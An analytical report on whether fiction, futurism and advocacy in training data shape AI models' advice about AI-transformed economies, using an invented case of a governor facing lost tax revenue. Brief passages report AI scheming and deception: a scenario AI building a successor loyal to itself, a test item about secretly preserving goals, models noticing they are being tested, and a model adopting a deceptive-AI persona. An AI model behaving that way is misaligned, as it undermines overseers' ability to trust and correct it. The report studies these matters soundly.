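# Fiction and speculation as what AI models know about a world changed by AI

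## The question: what a model draws on when there are no real cases

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a huge collection of existing writing. People use such models for advice on money, careers and law, where that writing includes many real cases. Some have begun to ask about situations in which AI itself has changed how an economy or a government works. In this report, a situation is AI-transformed if its main features result from AI more capable or more widely used than any in the historical record. Nobody has yet written up how such a situation turned out. People have instead written science fiction, non-fiction about possible futures (futurism) and advocacy, meaning text that aims to win support for a view or policy. A model's advice about AI-transformed situations may carry the habits of those genres,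 or it may come from somewhere else.

In an invented case, AI systems take over most of a province's clerical work in one year, and income-tax receipts fall by a fifth. The firm responsible offers to run the province's benefits office. The governor, who has ninety days before the budget, describes all this to a chat assistant and asks what to do.

Each part of her problem has happened before. Treasuries have lost revenue, employers have cut clerical jobs, and governments have contracted out their offices. But these changes have never happened together or this fast.

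### Why people want such advice

Several writers on AI policy hope for this kind of consultation on a much larger scale. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving situations. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* considers AI advisers that people and governments trust, that deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that can rely on one another's reasoning. He argues that such advisers would warn against an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems building ever more capable successors in quick succession) if and only if it were a real danger, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning. Wei Dai similarly argues in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence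 as a Safety Approach* that AI systems with enough strategic competence might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help humans arrange a pause. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* instead treats deference as a necessity. It argues that as AI systems improve, refusing to defer to them on more and more decisions becomes uncompetitive, so someone should work out how to defer safely.

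These writers acknowledge the weak point themselves. Goldhaber lists flattery of the user, bias from developers and the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise. Wei Dai's essay notes that high-level strategy gets "sparse or absent feedback from reality". A reader replying to Goldhaber's later essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise argues that current training makes up for its inefficiency with large volumes of data, so AI can excel at games, mathematics and coding and still lag in long-horizon strategy. It is unclear whether such training can produce good judgment where data are scarce, as they are for the governor's question.

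### What training gives a model to go on

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the huge collection. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research model with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. It learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text, then from another 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or better material. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the governor's message, a base model might produce a reply, more of her message, or the second chapter of a story that begins with it.

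Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million example conversations, then 270,000 pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text. The amount of text is a poor measure of its influence, but a difference this large makes it reasonable to ask whether leanings from pretraining survive.

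The name for such a leaning is a prior: the spread of answers a model leans towards before it weighs the details of the case. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, explain it with a man's lifespan. Someone says that a man is now 50 and asks how long he will live. A sensible answer combines his age with background knowledge of how long men usually live. In the notation of Bayesian statistics,

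$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis (he will live to 80) and *d* is the data (he is 50 now). The prior, *p(h)*, reflects how common such lifespans are. The likelihood, *p(d | h)*, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying them gives the weight the hypothesis deserves given the data. A chatbot need not do this calculation explicitly, and Zhu and Griffiths treat the resemblance to Bayesian inference as an assumption with some support.

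We can compare the governor with a tenant who asks about her rights after her landlord has entered the apartment without notice. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI question-answering on Canadian case law, uses that question as an example. Much has been written on such matters. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) draws on statutes that state what a tenant may claim and when a landlord forfeits the right to end a lease. *Evaluating Tenant-Landlord Tensions Using Generative AI on Online Tenant Forums* (2024) sorts tenants' own posts into eleven topics, including mould, deposits, noise and eviction. *JusticeBot* (2023) reports that in Quebec alone, the housing tribunal received almost 64,000 claims in 2021–22 and held almost 67,000 hearings.

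*JusticeBot* describes a tool that uses this record. For each legal test, the tool shows the user up to five cases in which a judge found the test met and up to five in which a judge did not. One pair, for example, contrasts a tenant who paid late ten times in eleven months with one who paid late twice in five months. A record like this shows what usually happens and which details change the outcome. It also has gaps. When the tool asked about their problem, 52% of recent users chose "Other", either because the listed options did not cover it or because they could not tell which applied.

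The governor supplies plenty of detail, but there is no body of similar cases from which a model could learn a base rate or what those details imply. It has no outcomes to show whether the fall in receipts matters more than the dependence on one firm, or whether ninety days is long enough to negotiate. When a model has learned little about what the details imply, its answer probably depends more on its prior. This is inferred from the formula, and nobody has measured it on a case like hers.

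### Five things the advice could come from

A model with a story prior would draw on the plots and roles of fiction and reproduce tropes such as the machine that turns on its maker or the lone inventor. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that something like this happens in models made by their own company, Anthropic, when a test scenario resembles the opening of a dramatic story. A model using this prior would advise the governor to treat the firm's offer as a bid for control, search the systems for a hidden purpose and find the one engineer who can shut them down. Caution alone would be weak evidence of a story prior, because a procurement lawyer would also hesitate to give a benefits office to the company that had just emptied the treasury. Better evidence would be advice that relies on motives or secrets absent from the governor's message, and that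 stays the same after she adds that auditors have examined the software and found that it only processes forms.

A promotional prior leans the opposite way, treating AI as the important or best option, as marketing and technology commentary do. The advice to the governor would be to accept the offer, perhaps after a pilot, pay for AI courses for the clerks and advertise the province as a centre of innovation. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) gives direct evidence of a similar leaning in everyday advice. It asked eleven models for ranked recommendations on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and AI appeared in about three quarters of the top-five lists, usually in first place. Those questions were about ordinary life, though, and the governor's case includes a reason for caution, since she has just lost a fifth of her income tax to AI. One could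 test for the leaning in her case by replacing the AI firm with a conventional contractor of equal price and record and checking whether the recommendation to sign weakens.

A model can also fall back on the ordinary-times default, which is to apply advice written for the world before the change as if the change had not happened. It might recommend drawing on reserves, freezing hiring, borrowing until revenue recovers, and retraining the clerks for other office jobs. These steps can be sound in a recession, but they fail here because the revenue may never recover and the other office jobs have gone too. The test for this default is to delete every mention of AI from the question, leaving only the fall in receipts and the unemployed clerks. If the answer hardly changes, it did not depend on the transformation.

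People also make this kind of mistake. They overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4, released in 2023, gave estimates that fit the period better. So a model can avoid applying present-day assumptions to another period, at least when it can learn from historians' work.

Most people would hope that a model draws on analogy with recorded history or on theory. It might compare the province with a town whose mine has closed, or with an oil-dependent state after a price collapse. It might reason from public finance that when income moves from wages to profits, revenue from a wage tax falls permanently, so the province must tax something else. Human writers on AI reason this way too; Goldhaber draws on Cold War deterrence. Advice of this kind should respond to the facts on which the comparison depends. If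 a user tells the model that the firm books its profits abroad, a recommendation to tax those profits has to change, whereas a plot about a scheming machine can stay the same. An analogy can still be a bad one, since a laid-off miner can look for work in the next town, but this is little help to an office worker if the next town has automated its offices too.

Finally, the model may have no settled expectation, in which case five wordings of the governor's question would produce five different policies. The wordings must all ask for the same thing. The variants of the landlord question in *CanLegalRAGBench* do not, since they take the landlord's side, ask about next steps, or ask how courts interpret the rule, and a good adviser should answer those differently. Trabelsi and colleagues used five paraphrases of each question so that no single wording would decide the result. For the governor's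 question, disagreement among the paraphrases would be the finding, but it should be checked for a pattern. If dramatic wording reliably produces a rebellion and dry wording reliably produces a budget memo, the model is basing its answer on the genre that the wording suggests.

One answer can draw on several of these sources. A model might open with a reserve fund, continue with a mining town and close by recommending the firm, so the tests work better on single recommendations than on whole replies. Advice to "consult stakeholders" fits all five sources, so it can't be used to tell which one the model drew on.

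### Why a model with no prior is unlikely

A model always starts with some expectation, at least in the literal sense that it assigns a probability to each possible next token at every step, including the first word of its reply to the governor. Those probabilities come from training, whatever the subject. Even equal probabilities for all policies would be a prior, and an odd one for a system trained on human writing.

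Zhu and Griffiths recovered priors from GPT-4 for events that have never happened. They gave it a year in which human-level AI arrives and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew a new starting year at random between 2024 and the model's answer, asked again, and repeated this for twelve rounds in each of a hundred chains. If the model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, the answers drift away from the starting point and settle on the prior. The median answer was 2042 for superhuman AI and, by the same method, 2050 for a Mars colony. These results show that GPT-4 had a definite leaning about events with no recorded instance, though they are of little use as forecasts today. They don't show whether that leaning came from novels, expert surveys or magazine articles, and they concern dates, which are much simpler to predict than policies.

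Priors also differ in strength. In a coin-flip task, the same procedure showed that GPT-4's prior favoured coins that land nearly always heads or nearly always tails, but Zhu and Griffiths note that the prior has only a weak effect on the estimates in this setting. Suppose, for illustration, that a coin gives seven heads in ten flips, and that a prior works like adding imaginary flips, split evenly between heads and tails. A prior towards extreme coins that adds only 0.4 of a flip moves the estimate from 0.70 to 7.2/10.4, or about 0.69. A prior towards fair coins that adds a hundred flips moves it to 57/110, or about 0.52.

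"No settled expectation" therefore makes most sense as a weak prior. Whatever the message contains can easily override a weak prior, which is good when the message contains informative facts but bad when only the phrasing has changed.

### Advising a person and acting in the scene

The governor is a human who will make the decision herself, and the model only advises her. In most experiments on how stories about AI affect models, however, the model is itself the AI in the scene. Tice and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to turn texts on AI safety into 4,174 questions that put the model in this role. In one, the model under test must design its own successor and choose whether the new system will adopt its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Tice and colleagues define an "alignment prior" as the distribution of good and bad behaviours from which a base model draws when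 it plays a given character.

Such questions measure what a model expects an AI to do. Its advice to the governor also depends on what it expects of firms, tax bases and unemployed clerks, so a model could do well on these questions and still give bad advice. For example, a model trained on stories about noble machines might behave impeccably in the successor test but overestimate how well an AI firm would run a benefits office.

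There is some evidence that training a model on advice can change its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The model then behaved much better in tests where it faced a dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this advice improved its behavior as much as a dataset about 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. But the experiment didn't test whether training on conduct changes advice. The advice was also limited to ethics, and a model had rewritten the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. A result about conduct can suggest, but not settle, whether stories about AI change what a model tells a governor about her budget.

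## What training text says about a world changed by AI

The case for worrying about stories depends on the premise that the available text about a world changed by AI is mainly speculative. This is partly true by definition, since situations that have never occurred have left no records. Researchers have only partly measured how much speculation training data contain and how much of it is fiction.

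Writing about AI and its effects comes in at least eight kinds:

- Novels and films, such as *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both appear in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on whether such stories teach AI systems to misbehave.
- Plot summaries and fan discussion. *Experimental Narratives* (2023), which compares stories by people and by OpenAI's GPT models, names fan-fiction forums and discussions of the video game *MO: Astray* as possible influences on the models.
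- Forecasts and scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, in which a system called Agent-4 works on a successor that will be loyal to it.
- Safety writing, such as the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.
- Company marketing, such as a product page for software that promises to do the work of an accounts department.
- Consultancy reports, such as an estimate of how many hours of office work a bank could automate.
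- Technology news, such as an article about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on military uses of AI.
- Policy papers, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

Novels, plot summaries and scenarios describe things that have not happened. The other kinds of text mix speculation with fact. A product page describes real software and benefits it may not have, and the Carnegie Mellon article is a true account of people discussing what AI might do. So a model can learn many facts about AI and still have only speculation about a case like the governor's.

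Factual genres also contain speculation. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026), a literary study, repeats a 2023 estimate that models would produce or enhance up to 90% of internet content by 2026. Someone sorting text by genre would count that forecast as academic writing.

### What the 9.30% figure counts

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Tice and colleagues, who removed as much discussion of AI as possible from a version of their training data. They wanted to test whether such discussion affects how a model expects an AI to behave, and found that it did. They removed every document that matched a list of words and phrases, which came to 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, the shorter stage that followed.

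The list of terms behind the 9.30% figure covered much more than science fiction. A document could match in two ways. It could contain any one of the names of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, 29 safety organisations or 9 AI companies, or any of 151 general terms. These general terms included "LLM" and "transformer", which can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. A document could also match by containing both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word suggesting harm or risk, such as "kills" or "dangerous". A report on OpenAI's finances would therefore match, as would a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that describes its cable as dangerous.

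Most flagged documents matched on a pair of words. The most common individual triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". The flagged text was mainly about science, software, biology, and military or government matters. Tice and colleagues include a podcast transcript among their samples. Most of it advertises a course on networking, and then a guest remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species.

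Tice and colleagues accepted such errors to miss as little as possible. They tested the list on 529 documents they had labelled by hand. They aimed to catch all 230 that showed AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The 9.30% therefore partly reflects the target they set. It is still a rough upper limit, because if the list catches nearly all text about hostile machines, such text makes up less than a tenth of this collection, and probably far less. But many of the labelled documents came from a search for science-fiction terms or from LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. They probably share more vocabulary with the list than an ordinary short story does, so the list may miss more stories than the test suggests.

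A keyword search for text about AI can also collect text that has little to do with it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) collected newspaper articles and 1.39 million Twitter posts that contained a term related to AI, and its terms included "big data" and "autonomous vehicle". When the analysis covered complete articles, fewer of the resulting topics were specific to AI, which suggests that many of the articles mention AI only in passing.

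### Fiction on the web and in books

Two other projects sort web text by kind, though neither singles out AI. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and applied them to 200 billion tokens. The "Creative Writing" format covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. AI is not one of the topics, and a story's topic depends on what it is about, so stories about a robot uprising and a volcano could both be labelled science and technology.

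Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, on narrative features such as conflict, emotion and the density of events. They found these features spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats. Narrative is broader than fiction, and one of their examples is a nervous first-person account of a job interview. Their definition of an event also excludes anything hypothetical or in the future, so the measure picks up novels but misses many forecasts. For example, "The machines replaced the clerks" contains an event but "the machines will replace the clerks" does not, though a model could learn much the same expectation from either.

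Researchers know more about books. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined BookCorpus, a set of free self-published e-books that OpenAI used to train its first GPT model and Google used to train its BERT model. Romance made up 26.1% of the books, fantasy 13.6% and science fiction 7.5%, and there was hardly any non-fiction. The books' writers apparently chose the genre labels themselves, and a science-fiction label doesn't show whether a book has an AI in it. BookCorpus is now mainly of historical interest. It holds just under a billion words, well under 1% of the amount of text that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining.

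Later collections contain far more non-fiction. Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books behind Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) gives figures that add up to about 746,000 works of fiction and 1.9 million of non-fiction, or 28% fiction. Developers value such books. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports that Meta used pirated-book collections despite an internal warning about legal risk, and that one internal message called books "actually more important than web data".

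Novels can influence a model even if they never mention AI. Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and one on a mixture that was a quarter novels. The version trained with novels was better at predicting words such as "she", "want" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. In unseen novels, its advantage was largest in passages where characters talked, touched or guessed at one another's intentions, usually at a turning point in the plot. A model that has learned to look for intentions might also look for them in the firm that offers to run the governor's benefits office, even when no robot is involved. BERT is an old model that fills in missing words and gives no advice, so this is only a suggestion of what to look for.

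*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested which books GPT-4 had memorised, because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. The researchers took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction, blanked out a character's name and asked the model to supply it. The passages contained no other names, and one of the researchers got none right when working from the text alone. GPT-4 supplied 24.4% of the missing names in novels from before 1923 and 23.5% in science fiction and fantasy. It supplied less than 6% in every other category, including 2.9% in romance. *Experimental Narratives* adapted the test to stories about artificial humans and found that the GPT models recognised only some of the literary works but every film and series script tested.

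Twelve of the twenty in-copyright books that GPT-4 had memorised best were science fiction or fantasy, including *Harry Potter*, *Dune* and *The Hunger Games*. An AI drives the plot of only one of the twelve, *Neuromancer*, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* has a robot character. The list is therefore weak evidence that fiction shapes what models expect of AI. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and current models may not have memorised the same books.

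### Why counting documents misleads

A genre's share of documents can differ greatly from its weight in training, partly because documents vary in length. The average book in BookCorpus has about 89,000 words. In a collection of 990 web pages of 1,000 words each and 10 novels of 90,000 words each, novels would make up 1% of the documents and 48% of the words.

Developers then change the proportions again by repeating some texts. If a collection has *n* documents of kind *k*, with average length *ℓ*, and training goes through each of them *r* times, the share of that kind in training is

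$$s_k = \frac{n_k\,\ell_k\,r_k}{\sum_j n_j\,\ell_j\,r_j}$$

where the sum runs over all kinds. If training goes through the web pages in the example three times and the novels once, the novels' share falls from 48% to 23%.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes such a scheme, in which training repeats text with higher quality ratings. This worked better than simply discarding text below a threshold. What counts as quality depends on the rater. One filter that Wettig and colleagues tested scores pages for educational value. They also worked out which mixture of pages would most improve results on a test of academic knowledge, and that mixture gave much more weight to science and academic writing. Choices like these probably favour a safety textbook over fan fiction. If so, a raw count overstates the influence of amateur stories and understates that of safety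 writing, some of which is just as speculative.

Repetition also happens by accident. Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038 in BookCorpus, and six of them appeared five times. Developers have since become more careful. C4, a widely used web collection, keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage that recurs. But this removes only identical wording, so if a thousand people summarise *2001* in their own words, all thousand summaries remain.

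Stories also reach models through text that isn't fiction. Chang and colleagues searched the web for ten-word strings from the books in their study. For books in copyright, many of the matches were on Goodreads, where readers post reviews and favourite quotations, and on sites with flashcards and study guides. GPT-4 tended to know books with more matches better, though for books published after 1928 the correlation was modest, between 0.21 and 0.41 depending on where they searched. A count of training text by genre would class most of those pages as non-fiction. It would also class the article in Transformer as non-fiction, though the article retells the standard plot about rebellious machines and includes a joke that a filter for "AI villain data" would have to remove it too.

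Knowing exactly how much of the training text is fiction or speculation would not show how much it influences a model. *The AI Fiction Paradox* points out that models trained on thousands of novels still write poor long fiction, so a large amount of one kind of text in the data does not guarantee an equally large effect on the output. *The Singapore Consensus* lists how a dataset's contents affect a model's behavior as a subject for future work.

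### The missing proportions

Nobody has published how much of any large training collection describes AI-transformed situations, how that text divides among fiction, forecasts, advocacy, marketing and other kinds, or how much of the creative writing on the web features an AI. Outsiders cannot work out these figures for GPT-4 because they do not have its data. Text about AI-transformed situations is speculative by definition, but nobody has measured whether it is mostly fiction. What Tice and colleagues found in their flagged documents is evidence against the claim that AI text in general is mostly fiction.

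A first estimate would be fairly easy to get. Researchers could take the documents in an open collection that match a word list like the one above, label them by format with the classifiers from Wettig and colleagues, and have people read a random thousand to see which describe a world changed by AI. If 5% did, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

### Real records, and when they reach a model

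People have begun to record, on a small scale, what AI does when it takes over real work. The study by Johnson and colleagues is an example from 2026, since rating passages for narrative features is a kind of clerical job. One researcher rated 400 passages by hand. The team compared three language models with human ratings and chose Google's Gemma, partly because it was cheap. Gemma labelled 25,000 passages, and two small models trained on those labels then handled the 13 million. The small models' agreement with human ratings of character and setting was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 among the human raters. Tice and colleagues report that about a billion tokens of machine-written text cost them roughly $500. These figures cover the quality and price of automated work, but the governor needs to know about the people who might otherwise have done it and the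 taxes they would have paid.

Other records describe how AI systems behave. Transformer describes two cases from 2025, neither of which mentions budgets or unemployed clerks. Redwood Research found that in some evaluations Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 inferred less than 10% of the time that it was being tested, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, explicitly mentioned being tested over 80% of the time. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that during training the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier experiment. Anthropic thought the likely cause was that the model had learned from published transcripts of that experiment. Those transcripts were a factual record, so if Anthropic is right, a factual record can teach a model the same role that a novel can.

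Economists' studies of jobs exposed to AI come closest to addressing the governor's problem. A good study can show whether employers hire fewer people for work that AI can partly do. But it describes an economy where most offices still employ clerks, and it cannot show what happens to a province that loses a fifth of its income tax revenue in one year.

New records also reach models late. Developers stop collecting text on a date called the training cutoff, then train, test and release the model, and people go on using it long afterwards. Tice and colleagues described their models in February 2026, but the pretraining text came from DCLM, a web collection released in 2024, which could not cover events in 2025. Commercial developers may use fresher text, but they too must wait for somebody to study a change and publish the results. If repetition matters as much as the work on memorised books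 suggests, a study published a month before the cutoff will also have little effect, because few people will have had time to quote or summarise it.

An assistant with web search can avoid part of this delay by finding a recent study while it answers. In Bayesian terms, the study is data about the case and doesn't change the prior the assistant got from training. But the assistant has to decide what to search for, and if it mistakes the governor's problem for an ordinary recession, it will search for information about recessions.

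## How stories, forecasts and campaigns select what they describe

Even a perfect count of the training text would only show what people chose to write about. People write about the plane that crashed and leave out the thousands that landed, so a reader who knew flying only from this writing would badly overestimate the danger. Writers on AI also choose their subjects, and there are no records of an AI-transformed world to check their accounts against.

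### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They were concerned with programs that gather general knowledge from text and assume that a claim found often is probably true. One such program, Knext, extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times.

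Their figures for road and air crashes show how large the distortion can be. The last column below is their count of mentions divided by their count of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers many years and countries, so these ratios are rough. But someone who judged by mentions alone would conclude that 23% of these crashes involved aeroplanes, when the true share was about 0.002%. As a formula,

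$$m_e \propto f_e\, r_e$$

where *m* is how often an event of kind *e* appears in text, *f* is how often it happens, and *r* is how much people write about each occurrence. Transport statistics supply *f* for crashes. Anyone who has both *m* and *f* can work out *r* and correct for it.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest that several things affect *r*. People leave out what their readers already expect, so they write about "a man with one leg" but rarely about a man with two legs. They report what they value, so an account of a forest fire mentions the houses but not the chipmunks. They skip trivial facts, even unusual ones. The rates also differ by genre.

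Some of the missing knowledge gets into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A language model can learn from such hints. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models were better at judging common things that people seldom mention, but that they also overestimated very rare things, which made the bias worse. They tested much earlier models than today's assistants, so their result is a reason to check whether current ones have the same problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem may be.

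### When nothing has happened yet

For an AI-transformed situation, *f* has no measured value. Nobody can count the provinces that have lost most of their clerical work and compare the total with the number of stories about them. Without *f*, nobody can work out *r* or correct the text. The counts reflect both what writers wanted to write about and what they believed was likely. Some of those beliefs are well informed, but a careful economist's view of the tax base ends up in the same collection as events a screenwriter invented for the plot, and no outcome exists to show which deserves more weight.

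The indirect hints don't help much here either. The sentence about the glass is informative because its writer has seen other glasses break. A novelist who writes "for once, the machines obeyed" implies that machines usually disobey, but only in the novel's invented world.

Fiction is a better source for the parts of life that AI doesn't change. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a program can extract general knowledge even from realistic fiction, and the characters in a robot novel still need sleep and worry about rent. Training text also contains plenty of real budgets, tenders and committee minutes, but it probably lacks text that combines this kind of administrative work with the changes AI brings. Neither procurement manuals nor thrillers explain how tendering rules apply to a supplier that has just replaced the province's clerks. A model could learn a lot about both subjects and still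 fail to connect them when the governor asks her question.

### What makes a good story

In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, an opinion article in Scientific American, the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross writes that authors in his genre are entertainers trying to earn a living, and that any foresight is "strictly coincidental". He argues that earlier authors have taught the audience what to expect, so later ones recycle their material along with its biases, and he compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier models. A 2009 essay in Locus, a science-fiction magazine, also argues that reading or writing the genre gives nobody a special ability to foresee the future.

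If Stross is right, many stories about rebellious machines copy a few originals, so a thousand such stories are not a thousand independent judgments that machines will rebel. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which reports on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, traces the plot back to *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". The play's robots destroy their masters, and later writers retold the story many times, most famously in the *Terminator* films. A model trained on all the copies could predict rebellion more confidently than any of the writers did.

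Stories also need conflict that the audience can follow and that somebody might win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. He thought this might be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but would be dull to watch. So besides exaggerating danger, fiction favours dangers that people can fight, and may neglect worse ones that the hero could do nothing about.

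In film, the AI also has to be visible. The Royal Society's report gives this as one reason fictional AI so often has a human body. Software that processes benefit claims is hard to show on film because it has no face and its mistakes appear in letters to people who live miles apart.

Content studies give some idea of the themes that result. Cave and Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

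- People live much longer, or they lose their identity.
- They no longer have to work, or nobody needs their work.
- Machines fulfil their desires, or people stop needing one another.
- AI gives them power over others, or it turns against them.

In each pair, control over the machines links the hope to the fear. The governor's clerks clearly belong under the second pair, but her tax receipts don't obviously fit any of the eight headings, which cover what AI does to people, not how a government pays its staff. The headings are too broad to show that no novel mentions taxation. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) analysed almost a hundred recent works of science fiction alongside interviews with experts to examine the gap between killer robots and the policy problems that AI is likely to cause soon.

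The genre has exceptions, such as E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend completely on a machine that then fails, and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent AI systems run a whole society. But procurement, software that works in two districts out of five, and committees that postpone decisions would usually slow the plot, so a novelist with limited pages and few characters has good reason to leave them out.

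### What sells a forecast and what serves a campaign

A forecast has to interest someone who is deciding what to do, such as an investor, an official or a worried parent. "Most clerical work will be gone by 2030" is more likely to keep that person reading than "Offices will adopt this unevenly over twenty years, and some will abandon it." Futurism therefore probably overstates speed and scale, and understates how long an invention takes to come into ordinary use. It also tends to follow one main cause, because a writer who lets software, interest rates and government all change at once soon has nothing definite to predict.

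There is much less research on futurism than on films, so part of this is conjecture, but the Royal Society's workshops found the same tendency towards extremes in non-fiction. One of their examples is a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, which put the end of war, disease and poverty high on the list of what people might hope for from AI. Geraci and Robinson, writing in the religious-studies journal *Zygon*, see apocalyptic tendencies in popular science as well as in entertainment. Some forecasters write about slow adoption, and a dramatic forecast can be correct. But because selection favours dramatic forecasts, their number is poor evidence that any one of them is correct.

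Advocacy starts from a decision that somebody wants, such as a law, a donation or a purchase. A campaign to restrict AI has reason to dwell on the worst credible outcome. A vendor has reason to publicize a customer who saved a million dollars, but not one who cancelled after a disappointing pilot. Both gain from exaggerating how much depends on acting now, and both tend to leave out the drawbacks of what they propose and the cases where it would make little difference.

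Journalists then make their own choices about what to emphasize. Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* describes this from the perspective of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute wanted to steer the discussion away from dystopian images, but every article about its early work on AI featured the Terminator. A model trained on that coverage would learn to associate AI policy with killer robots, partly against the campaigners' wishes.

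Fiction also influences what people build. Stross complains that technology billionaires have mistaken old novels for plans, citing the $10 billion Mark Zuckerberg spent on the Metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Fiction therefore has a little predictive value, since rich readers may pay for the gadgets in it, though the consequences may not follow the book.

### Five patterns in the governor's case

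The genres share several patterns. Each has some truth in it, and each would affect advice to the governor if an adviser followed it. Only tests of models' recommendations can show whether models follow these patterns.

Films and warnings often describe sudden catastrophe. An adviser who saw the fall in receipts as the start of a collapse would tell the governor to declare an emergency, freeze spending and perhaps order employers to switch the AI systems off. But if income tax supplies 40% of her revenue, losing a fifth of that tax cuts the total by 8%, which is serious, but reserves and borrowing might cover it for a year. The greater danger is that the money never comes back, and emergency measures don't help much with a loss that lasts for years. Every later budget would start from the lower figure, and more people would claim benefits just as the province had less money to pay them.

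An adviser who pictures a hostile machine would follow the story prior and tell the governor to distrust the offer and search the software for a hidden purpose. Security testing makes sense for any system that pays out public money. But even software that follows its instructions can reject thousands of valid claims because someone copied an eligibility rule wrongly, and the firm can still double its price once the province has dismissed everyone who knew how to run the office. The governor needs an appeals process, published error rates and a contract she can end to deal with these risks.

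Films also tend to give AI very few makers. For *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues examined the 142 most influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020. They found 116 AI researchers in 86 of the films, or fewer than one and a half per film, and only nine were women. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the study, 22% of the male researchers built human-like AI to fulfil their own desires, such as replacing someone they had lost. An adviser with this lone inventor in mind would tell the governor to win over the firm's founder, or to find a genius who could build a rival system for the province. The real firm probably has a board, lenders, a cloud-computing supplier and a sales department with targets, so the founder's personal promise may be worth little. The governor can't act alone either, because she needs the treasury, the procurement office and a majority on the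 budget committee, and a union may take her to court.

The idea of instant abundance comes more from marketing and optimistic futurism. The advice would be to sign with the firm, cut taxes to attract others like it and promise every resident a share of the new wealth. Suppose employers in the province used to pay their clerks 10 billion a year and now pay the firm 4 billion for the same work. The employers gain 6 billion, but the province was taxing the 10 billion as wages. If the firm reports its profits in another country and the employers' shareholders live there too, the province can become more productive while collecting less tax. Before promising anything, the governor has to find out who receives the gain, whether she has the legal power to tax it, and when the first payment would arrive.

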